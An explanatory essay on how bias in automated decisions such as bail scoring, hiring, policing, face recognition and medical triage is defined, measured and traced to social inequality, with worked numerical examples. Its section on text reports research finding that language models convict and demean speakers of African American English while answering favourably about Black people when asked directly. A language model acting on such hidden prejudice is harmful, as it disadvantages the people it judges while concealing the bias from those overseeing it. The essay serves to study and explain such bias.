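# Bias in automated decisions: how it is detected and why it reflects social inequality

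## What counts as bias in an automated decision

An automated decision system is a computer program that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer, which an institution uses to make a decision about that person. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to decide who waits for trial in jail, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Some are point systems that a clerk could add up by hand. Others are statistical models that developers fit to records of many past cases, a method called machine learning. The results often differ by race, sex, age, income or origin, and people commonly call these differences bias.

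People use the word "bias" for quite different findings. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from ten years of work at four leading research venues. In 155 of them (82%), they found no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. *Bias by Design* (2025), on AI in health care, reports that the field has no standard definition of bias. One author may mean that a system makes mistakes, another that it marks women down for being women, and another that its correct output reflects an unjust society. These problems need different remedies, because better data may fix a system's mistakes but will not fix an injustice that the data already record correctly.

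### One case, from record to action

Suppose the police arrest a woman named Dana, and a judge must decide whether to release her before her trial. The court uses a pretrial risk assessment, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released. The program assesses Dana only because an officer chose to arrest her. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a fairness check on the people a system assesses can miss unfairness in how they came to be assessed, such as policing that targets racial minorities.

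The program uses *features*, which are facts from Dana's record: her age, her past arrests, and whether she has missed court before. People choose which features to include. Mitchell and colleagues describe one risk assessment whose designers decided, for reasons of fairness, that missed court dates would stop counting against a defendant after a set time. Some features may be *protected traits*, characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Even after a protected trait is deleted, other features can still carry information about it. These features are called *proxies*. In a segregated city, for example, a ZIP code is a proxy for race.

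The *true target* is what the court wants to know, and the *label* is the recorded outcome that developers can train a model to predict. If the court wants to know whether a defendant will turn up for her court date, the two are nearly the same, since a clerk notes who appears. They differ more if the court wants to know whether she will commit a crime. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) explains that nobody can really measure who committed a crime, so developers use arrests instead. If the police arrest one group more readily than others for the same conduct, that group will appear in the data to commit more crime.

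The model combines the features into a *score*, an estimate of the chance of the outcome. Ideally, the score equals the share of people with Dana's features who have the outcome, or r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose Dana scores 30% for missing court. She will either appear or not, so an auditor can't check that number from her case alone, but can check the scores across many people. The scores are *calibrated* if 30% of people who score 30% miss court, 60% of those who score 60% do, and so on.

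A *threshold*, or cut-off, turns the score into a flag. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *a* be the harm of flagging someone who would have appeared, and *b* the harm of failing to flag someone who would not. Flagging a person with score *r* carries an expected harm of (1 − *r*) × *a*, and leaving that person alone carries *r* × *b*. Flagging therefore does less harm whenever *r* is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and Dana falls below it. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 20% and Dana gets a flag with the same record. Someone has to choose how bad one mistake is relative to the other, because data cannot settle that ratio.

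The judge makes the final decision and may override the flag, and overrides can introduce differences of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Albright's finding that judges overrode bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, by imposing cash bail that the risk score did not call for.

The *action* that follows a score also matters. Besides release, bail and detention, courts could offer text-message reminders, money for transport or paid childcare, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Dana may lose her job if a mistaken flag puts her in jail, but she is hardly harmed if it only sends her a reminder. For this reason, some philosophers will not call a score fair or unfair until they know its use. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system raises more false alarms for Black inmates than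 for white ones. That seems unfair to the Black inmates if a flag means prison, but not if it means a useful service.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the court now releases 1,000 people, scores them all, and keeps the scores from the judges. If the court acted on the flags, it would change the outcomes it needs for the test, because detention would prevent a missed court date and a reminder might. Of the 1,000 people, 200 miss court, so the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 20%. The system flags 250 people, and 150 of them miss court.

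| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Three measures come from this table:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags: 150 / 200 = 75%. The remaining 25% are false negatives.
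- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags: 100 / 800 = 12.5%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 150 / 250 = 60%.

The denominators are easy to mix up. The same 100 false alarms make up 12.5% of the people who came to court and 40% of the people who were flagged. The usual definition of the false positive rate, which Barocas and colleagues also use, divides by the people without the outcome, who here are those who came to court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides by the people who were flagged instead.

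Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The system gets 850 of 1,000 people right, or 85%, but a system that flagged nobody would score 80% and find none of the 200 people who miss court. Among the more specific measures, a low false positive rate matters to someone who would have come to court anyway, while the positive predictive value matters to a judge looking at a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so no setting is best for everyone.

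To compare groups, an auditor fills in one such table for each. Researchers have turned these comparisons into formal fairness criteria, some of which usually cannot be met at the same time.

### Four findings that share a name

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others. Under this definition, a systematic error that wrongs nobody is not bias, and neither is a single unfair result. They sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and attitudes, technical bias from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias from the way people use a system once it is in place. These categories are still useful for tracing causes, but they are less helpful for interpreting an audit result, because an auditor who reports bias could have found any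 of four things.

A **disparity** is any measured difference between groups, whether or not it is unfair. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities, the service covered more than double the share of white residents that it did of Black residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency and had not used race. Barocas and colleagues note that there would have been no similar outcry if the service had favored ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The gap could be the same size in both cases, so the objection must depend on something else, here the history of segregation.

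An estimate has a **systematic statistical error**, which statisticians call bias, when its average value differs from the true value. If Amazon's estimated delivery times were always a few hours too early, they would be biased in this sense, even though no social groups were involved. The error becomes a matter of fairness when it differs between groups. Mitchell and colleagues mention credit records that count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically used informal lending more, so such records understate how reliably their members repay.

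**Unequal treatment because of a trait** means that the trait itself, or a signal of it such as a name, changes the decision while the rest of the case stays the same. An **unjust result** is a moral judgment that measurement alone cannot establish. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even perfectly measured crime data, though free of statistical bias, would still be morally biased because crime rates reflect social conditions, including how the law defines crime. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues on similar grounds for distinguishing several biases with different roots, some technical and some social.

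Waters and Honenberger (2025) classify bias differently in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, where they look for one definition that covers every use of the word. They reject "deviation from a standard", a definition they attribute to Danks and London, because it would count every crime and every failed athletic tryout as a bias. They prefer the philosopher Kelly's idea that a bias breaks some relevant symmetry, and they distinguish error biases (output that does not match reality), inequality biases (different treatment of different groups) and process biases (reasoning that departs from an ideal procedure). It is hard to dispute their points that a system can be biased in one of these ways but not another, and that some asymmetries are useful. For example, a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green cards ignores a relevant difference between citizens and noncitizens. But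 their inequality category includes both a gap between group results and a penalty for belonging to a group, which can occur separately.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, and proving it usually involves showing that the decision would have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In employment cases of this kind, the worker shows that a practice selects groups at different rates, and the employer may respond with a business reason for it. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

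Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact during 2026. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026, Courthouse News Service) describes a Justice Department legal opinion of June 9. The opinion criticizes the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, for allowing liability on effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up bringing such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would leave disparate impact in the statute. Barocas and colleagues note that the guidelines never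 bound the courts, and that a 1991 amendment put disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

### The four meanings in practice

If 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, a blood test that makes no mistakes will flag 200 out of 1,000 people in the first group and 100 out of 1,000 in the second. This difference is only a disparity, because every result is correct and the laboratory need not know who belongs to which group. Evening out the rates would do harm, since to flag 150 people in each group, the laboratory would have to miss 50 sick people in the first and alarm 50 healthy people in the second. The disease may well be more common in the first group for an unjust reason, such as polluted housing, but a test that finds the sick so that doctors can treat them does not add to that injustice.

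Equal selection rates can also hide a useless test. An employer might ignore the applications and hire by lottery. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups could do the job well, and the lottery picks 200 from each group. There is no disparity and no unequal treatment, but on average only 40 of the 200 people hired from each group can do the job well. A statistician would call the method noisy rather than biased, because it wrongly hires as many people as it wrongly rejects. If this is bias at all, it is bias in the sense of an unjust result. An able applicant who is rejected can complain that she deserved a competent assessment, regardless of how anyone else fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such complaints non-comparative.

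Barocas and colleagues describe a worse version, in which a company selects carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. Suppose careful interviews yield 150 good hires out of 200 from the favored group, while the lottery still yields 40 out of 200 from the other. The selection rates remain equal, but the company is now treating people differently because of their group. A few years later, the neglected group will appear to perform badly in the company's own records.

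Unequal treatment can also cancel out in the averages. Suppose a résumé-scoring system subtracts ten points from Black applicants' scores for management jobs and adds ten for warehouse jobs. If Black applicants apply for the two in equal numbers and otherwise resemble the white applicants, the two groups' average scores match. A *counterfactual test*, which reruns each application with only the stated race changed, would reveal the unequal treatment because every score would move by ten points. If the white applicants' scores are right, the system also makes a systematic error within each type of job. Comparing the groups job by job would reveal the pattern too, but only if an auditor thought to split the data that way.

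One way to test for bias is to change only a person's race or sex on a form and see whether the decision changes. The decision may change for a legitimate reason, since the right medication sometimes depends on race where race correlates with an underlying medical cause. Bias can also remain when the decision stays the same, because race and sex affect where people live and what they study, and the test leaves those details unchanged. Barocas and colleagues consider this a brittle test of discrimination.

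The hardest case is an accurate prediction that reflects an unjust disadvantage. Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law*, which Barocas and colleagues quote, describes how many Black veterans of the Second World War never applied for government-guaranteed mortgages because they expected the Veterans Administration to turn them down for being Black. They built up no home equity, and their grandchildren inherited less. Suppose a bank's model, with no access to race, correctly estimates that one of those grandchildren has a 30% risk of default because she has few savings. Across many applicants, such estimates will produce a racial disparity. Whether the result is also unjust depends on what the bank owes people whose position it did not cause.

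The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a lender who acts on such a score compounds the earlier injustice by carrying it into a new domain. On Hellman's account, this gives the lender a moral reason to act differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. Another philosopher, Eva, starts from the opposite intuition, that it would be unfair to score two groups as equally risky when one really is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this intuition is universal. Airports scan everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and most people think fairness requires this. The analogy is limited, since a bag scan takes each passenger a minute and a bad loan can ruin the borrower. But Hellman's argument does not require the lender to understate the risk. Mitchell and colleagues note that a lender could offer longer terms at lower interest, which is not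 possible when it can only grant or deny the loan.

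## How social inequality reaches automated decisions

Critics of automated decisions often sum up the problem as "bias in, bias out". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Groups live in unequal conditions, and institutions also watch, judge and record them unequally.
2. The records that developers collect contain these differences.
3. A model fitted to the records reproduces their patterns, including the differences between groups.
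4. An institution that acts on the model's scores therefore puts the same groups at a disadvantage again.

Few people dispute the first step, but the second and third depend on details such as which outcome the developers use as the label and who decides which cases enter the records. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) call the argument "folk wisdom" and prove that in some settings the reverse is true, and the model favors a group more when the people who produced the data were more prejudiced against it. Whether a model is an improvement also depends on what it replaces, since a model that inherits some prejudice from judges may still be better than the judges.

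### Accurate records of unequal conditions

Inequality can affect a decision even when nobody makes a mistake or is prejudiced. Suppose a court assesses 1,000 defendants from a poor district and 1,000 from a rich one. Of these, 400 from the poor district and 100 from the rich one have no reliable way to get to court. People without transport miss court 35% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time, wherever they live. The base rate of missed court dates is therefore 20% in the poor district and 12.5% in the rich one.

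A model that has data on transport will give a score of 35% to defendants without transport and 10% to the rest, and both scores are accurate. With the threshold at 20%, it flags everyone without transport, or 40% of defendants from the poor district and 10% of those from the rich one. The base rates differ by a factor of 1.6 but the flag rates differ by a factor of 4, because the threshold turns a moderate difference in risk into a yes or a no. More data will not narrow this gap, since the existing data are correct, but paying for rides to court might. If rides brought everyone's rate of missed court dates down to 10%, the districts would have the same base rate, and a refitted model would flag nobody.

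### Unequal detection

Records can also differ between groups that behave the same way. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 residents, 10% of whom commit one offense a year. If the police detect half of the offenses in the first district and a quarter in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first more heavily, the records will contain 500 offenders from the first district (5% of residents) and 250 from the second (2.5%). A model fitted to these records will score people in the first district as twice as risky as people in the second, although both are equally likely to offend.

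This error is hard to detect with the same kind of data that caused it. If an auditor compares the scores with next year's arrests, and the police have not changed their habits, the scores will look well calibrated. The recorded rate is the offense rate multiplied by the detection rate, and the records show only the product. A recorded rate of 5% could mean that 10% of people offend and the police catch half of them, or that 20% offend and the police catch a quarter. The records can even rank the districts in the wrong order. If 10% of people in the first district offend and the police catch half of them, its recorded rate is 5%. If 15% offend in the second district and the police catch a quarter, its recorded rate is only 3.75%.

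To separate the two factors, an auditor needs a measure of offending that does not depend on the police. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes one attempt, in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac used public health data to estimate where people in Oakland, California, were likely to be using drugs. Health surveys have errors too, since some people will not admit to drug use, but there is no obvious reason for those errors to follow patrol routes.

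The same arithmetic applies wherever someone has to look for an outcome before recording it. Tax fraud enters the records after an audit, and a diagnosis enters them after a visit to a doctor. Medical spending, which some health systems have used to measure illness, also depends on access to care.

### Too few examples of a group

Developers usually fit a model by reducing its errors across the whole training set, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose the training set has 950 patients from one group and 50 from another, and a blood value signals a disease in the first group but is unrelated to it in the second. A rule based on that value classifies 90% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly, for an overall accuracy of 88%. Raising the small group's accuracy to 90% would add only 20 correct answers in 1,000, so a developer who watches the overall figure could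 easily overlook the problem.

The best-known evidence of such a gap is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and two of them misclassified nearly 35% of those women. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, objects in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that people have wrongly cited this figure as an error rate for face recognition. The objection is correct, because guessing a person's gender is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

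In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. The gaps persist in its newer results, but their size varies enormously between products. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), NIST compared about 858,000 photographs with a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs, using one match threshold for everyone and country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. One algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women to somebody else in the database about 200 times as often as it did European women. With another algorithm, the rates of wrong matches for different groups were within a factor of three of each other.

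Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the database contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances of a false match. When NIST adjusted for group size, the false match rates in its examples for West African women were about 4 to 60 times the rate for European women. Grother (2026) reports a simpler comparison in *Face Recognition*, using two photographs at a time. One algorithm mistook two Polish men aged 20 to 35 for the same person about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two Ghanaian men of that age about once in 1,550.

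Even low false match rates like these matter when someone searches a large database. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. A woman who is not in the database then has about an 18% chance of matching somebody, and a man about 0.8%. A false match at a boarding gate may let a stranger onto a plane, while one in a criminal investigation can put an innocent person in jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026.

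It is less certain how much of this comes from too few examples. NIST blames developers for training on data that lack diversity and for not training their algorithms to equalize false positives, but its *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation only as a possible cause of the gaps. NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes, so its results are much better evidence of the gaps than of their causes. Underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people also lead to more missed matches. Better representation does not always remove a disparity. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that under-representation does not fully explain why models that read chest X-rays miss more illness in Black and female patients than in white and male ones.

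### Past decisions and missing outcomes

Some developers train a model to predict what people decided rather than what happened afterward. Rambachan and Roth note that this is common in hiring software, where the model may be trained to predict whether a recruiter chose the applicant. If the recruiters held a group to a higher standard, the model will learn to do the same, as the saying "bias in, bias out" implies.

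The obvious remedy is to use a later outcome, such as how well an employee performed, but these outcomes are known only for some people. An employer sees the performance only of the people it hired, a bank learns who repays only among those it lent to, and the police learn who carries contraband only by searching. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Rambachan and Roth analyze what happens when prejudice determines who gets selected.

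Suppose 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians match in every detail that police record, such as age, place and time. Officers also see how each person behaves, which nobody records. They judge correctly that in each group 20 people have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, 30 have a 20% chance and 50 have a 4% chance, for an average of 18%. They search white pedestrians whose chance is at least 30%, but prejudice leads them to search Black pedestrians at a lower threshold. A developer might fit any of three models to the resulting records.

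| Officers' bar for searching Black pedestrians | Searched | Expected finds | Predicted chance of contraband, learned from searched people | Predicted chance of being searched | Predicted chance of a search that finds contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (same as for white pedestrians) | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 50 | 16 | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| No bar (everyone searched) | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% | 18% |

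The top row applies to white pedestrians in every case. When officers use a 10% bar for Black pedestrians, the model that learns from searched people scores Black pedestrians at 32% and white pedestrians at 50%, although the two groups behave identically. The prejudiced searches add many Black people who were carrying nothing to the data, which lowers the model's risk score for Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth call this effect *bias reversal*. The other two models inherit the prejudice. The last one repeats the mistake made with the two districts, because it counts an offense that nobody looked for as no offense.

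The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let Y be 1 if a person carries contraband and 0 if not, X the recorded details, U the unrecorded behavior, and R = 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. An officer searches when E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ *c* − *τR*, where *c* is the threshold for searching a white pedestrian and *τ*, the strength of the prejudice, is how much lower the threshold is for a Black pedestrian. The model estimates E[Y | X, R, searched], the average of Y among searched people with the same X and R. The Black pedestrians whom a larger *τ* adds to the data are less likely to carry contraband than those officers were already searching, so the average for Black pedestrians can only fall or stay the same.

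Prejudice in hiring raises the standard that applicants from the disfavored group must meet. A manager who hires only exceptional Black applicants creates records in which Black employees do exceptionally well, and a model fitted to those records will favor Black applicants. The same effect can also hurt a group that past decision-makers favored. If a college admits some students under a lower standard, their later grades may lead a model to mark down similar applicants.

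Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk program from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the unrecorded behavior. They then deleted the results of some searches, as if the officers had never made them, and varied the threshold for searching Black and white pedestrians to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on searched people placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. This confirms the mathematics on realistic data, but because the prejudice was simulated, it does not show which effect dominates in a real police department.

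The proof depends on several assumptions. Officers must see something useful that the records omit, and they must honestly record what they find, without planting evidence on Black pedestrians or ignoring it on white ones. The developer must not correct for the missing outcomes. Prejudiced officers must also make otherwise sound judgments and discriminate only by applying a different threshold to each race. This last assumption seems to me the most likely to fail.

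The company described earlier interviewed one group carefully and hired from a second by lottery, so a model fitted to its employees' performance would rate the second group lower. Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or noisier judgments about one group, may lead to different conclusions.

In their 2018 study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a model could make better bail decisions than the judges whose decisions had produced its data. They could not observe whether jailed defendants would have come to court if released, so they relied on the fact that courts assign cases almost at random, which means strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges released, had the model pick which of them to jail as well, and compared the outcome with strict judges' results. In their simulations,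 the model could reduce jailing without increasing crime, and narrow racial gaps at the same time.

This is a serious objection to rejecting such models because their data come from biased courts. But a model can outperform judges and still reproduce some of their bias or that of the police. The result also depends on the recorded outcome being the one the court should care about, and on judges following the model. The overrides Albright found suggest that a real court might lose part of the gain.

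### Why deleting a trait is not enough

Developers often respond to bias by removing race or sex from the data. Suppose a company has 1,000 male and 1,000 female employees, and its managers promoted 40% of the men and 20% of the women out of prejudice. The developers delete sex and keep one other feature, whether the person has ever worked part-time, which is true of 200 men and 800 women. Part-time work did not affect the managers' decisions.

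A model trained on the managers' decisions, with sex deleted from the data, can still use work history. Of the 1,000 people who had always worked full-time, managers promoted 320 men and 40 women, or 36%. Of the 1,000 who had worked part-time, they promoted 80 men and 160 women, or 24%. The model learns these rates as scores, which average 33.6% for men and 26.4% for women. Deleting sex therefore reduces the gap from 20 points in the managers' decisions to about 7 in the average scores. But if the company recommends everyone who scores above 30%, it recommends 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a wider gap than the managers produced. It also passes over 200 men because they had worked part-time, as most of the women had.

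With more features, such as job titles, hobbies and colleges, a model can often reconstruct the deleted trait almost perfectly, so the results are about the same as if the trait had been left in. Rambachan and Roth point out that this can help a group as well as hurt it. If prejudice in the data would make a model favor a group, a model that can reconstruct group membership will favor it too. They also argue that letting a model use race can sometimes reduce discrimination, which matters in the dispute over race in clinical equations.

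Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. On data from other sources, the models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

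The researchers then looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. Removing bone density information from the X-rays or restricting the data to one hospital or one machine made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance.

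In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but they predicted race less accurately and did not carry over well to another institution. When predicting race, the models seem to have picked up on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

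A model built to find pneumonia could therefore use race, and a doctor looking at the same image would have no way of noticing. This doesn't prove that such a model does use race, but deleting the race column from a hospital's data offers little reassurance that it doesn't.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for finding such risks before anyone trains a model. The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT looks for *shortcuts*, which are features that help a model get the right answer in the training data but will not help it elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often puts a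 ruler next to the lesion, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. It will then do badly on a patient who sends in a phone picture.

G-AUDIT gives each attribute of a dataset two numbers:

- *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | A), or the drop in uncertainty about the label Y once the attribute A is known, with an adjustment for chance.
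- *Detectability* measures how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the image, text or other input.

An attribute is a likely shortcut if its utility and detectability are both high. Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labeled malignant or benign. The year of the photograph had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, and the image's height and width scored nearly as high. These details probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. Sex scored 0.003 and 0.168, and skin color 0.000 and 0.424. To estimate how much a shortcut could reduce performance, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and reversed its link with cancer in the test set. When the mark's utility matched that of year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2, which they treat as an approximate worst case.

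Skin color could still be a problem in this collection. Utility measures whether an attribute goes along with the label, so a collection with hardly any dark-skinned patients would score close to zero however badly a model served them. The tool's results on medical notes are also easy to misread. In two of three tasks of finding stigmatizing language about patients, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But the obstetrics patients were all female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black, so specialty was itself a proxy for sex and race. Drenkow and colleagues describe the tool's findings as hypotheses. A feature with a real causal link to the disease will also score high on both measures, and it takes an expert to distinguish it from a source of bias.

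### Feedback

So far the records have been fixed, but in practice a decision often determines which records the institution collects next. Ensign and colleagues study this in predictive policing, where software assigns patrols based on past incidents. They model the process as an urn of colored balls, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

A city has one officer, two districts, A and B, and an urn containing red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same color goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the city's estimate of A's share of its crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

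Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate. The share of red balls in the urn then settles at a random value rather than at one half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely. The city may end up sending 80% of its patrols to A only because officers happened to find a few more crimes there in the first weeks, and further patrols will not correct the mistake.

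Now suppose that the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If *x* is the share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

At *x* = 50% this comes to 47.6%, which is A's true share of the crime. If the process stopped there, the city would have the right answer. But the new balls shift patrols toward B, the extra patrols discover more crime there, and the same small difference is added to the urn again. The result is below *x* for any mix of the two colors, so the red share keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues prove that it goes to zero with probability 1, which means that a difference of one percentage point eventually sends every patrol to B.

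Residents also report crimes, and because their reports do not depend on where the officer is, they weaken the loop, but they do not remove it. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, residents report crime at the true rate, and the city gives their reports and officers' discoveries equal weight. A should then get a third of the patrols, but it gets about 27% under the formula of Ensign and colleagues.

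The researchers repeated the exercise with figures from Oakland, pairing the district with the most recorded incidents with the one that had the second most. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it sent that district 100% of patrols. The researchers also ran PredPol, a commercial program that models crime like earthquake aftershocks. Its patrol rates varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

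Their remedy is to discard some of the discoveries. After the officer finds a crime, the researchers draw a second ball and add a ball for that crime only if the two draws differ in color. If 90% of patrols go to A, this discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B, which cancels out the difference in attention. Under this rule the urn converges to the true ratio, and PredPol's predictions also stayed near the correct value when the researchers filtered its input the same way.

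The remedy assumes that officers who visit a district find crime in proportion to how much there is. In the earlier example of two districts with equal offending, the police detect half of the offenses in one and a quarter in the other. If that gap remained even with equal patrols, because officers stop people more readily in the first district, the uncorrected urn would send every patrol there. The corrected urn would send two-thirds, which is better but still more than the half that equal offending warrants. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not track the true rates. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that the loop can occur and how it works, but not how far it has distorted patrols in any particular city.

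### Prejudice in text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting words in very large collections of text. They can pick up the prejudices of the people who wrote that text, even if nobody chooses a prejudiced label. Developers train the models further to avoid openly racist answers, which makes the remaining prejudice harder to see.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, examines whether language models are prejudiced against speakers of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The study adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. The researchers gave the models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and had them describe the writer,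 suggest a job or decide an imaginary criminal case. The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and they were more likely to convict its speakers and to sentence them to death. The same models could be quite positive when asked about Black people directly. Training with human feedback had improved their explicit statements about race but had not removed the dialect prejudice.

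Removing names and photographs from job applications would therefore not protect someone whose writing reveals a dialect. The experiment gave the models only a few sentences, far less than a recruiter or a court would normally have, and a model with a full work history might give the dialect less weight. It also tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the size of the effect does not carry over to current ones. In some medical tests, language models have shifted care toward a disadvantaged group, so prejudice in the text does not always push a model's decisions in the same direction.

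## When the recorded outcome is a poor measure of need

A hospital that offers extra help to its sickest patients wants to know who needs care, but its records show who received care and what that care cost. *Label bias* is the error that results when developers train a model on a substitute measure that is less accurate for some groups than for others. Arrests have this flaw as a measure of crime. In medicine, the gap between care received and care needed usually comes from *access*, meaning whether a patient can get an appointment, take time off for it and persuade a doctor to order a test.

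### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose two patients are equally ill. Over a year, a hospital spends $1,000 on the first and $700 on the second, who has no car and misses appointments. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the first patient the higher score. If the hospital has one place in a program for the sickest, the first patient gets it. Checking the model's predictions against the bills won't reveal the problem, because the predictions match the bills.

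Let *N* be need and the label be spending, *C* = *aN*, where *a* is the amount spent per unit of need. Suppose *a* is $1,000 in group A and $700 in group B. A model that predicts *C* perfectly will rank patients correctly by need within each group but not between groups. If a patient from group A and a patient from group B have the same score, their needs are *C*/1,000 and *C*/700, so the patient from group B has 43% greater need.

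When a program admits only patients above a threshold, ranking them by predicted cost can exclude one group completely. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients at every level of need from 1 to 10, and the program has 300 places. Ranking by cost fills them with the group A patients at levels 10, 9 and 8, who will cost $10,000, $9,000 and $8,000 each. The sickest patients in group B will cost only $7,000 each, so nobody from group B gets in. Ranking by need would instead admit all 200 patients at level 10 and half of those at level 9, and about half the places would go to each group.

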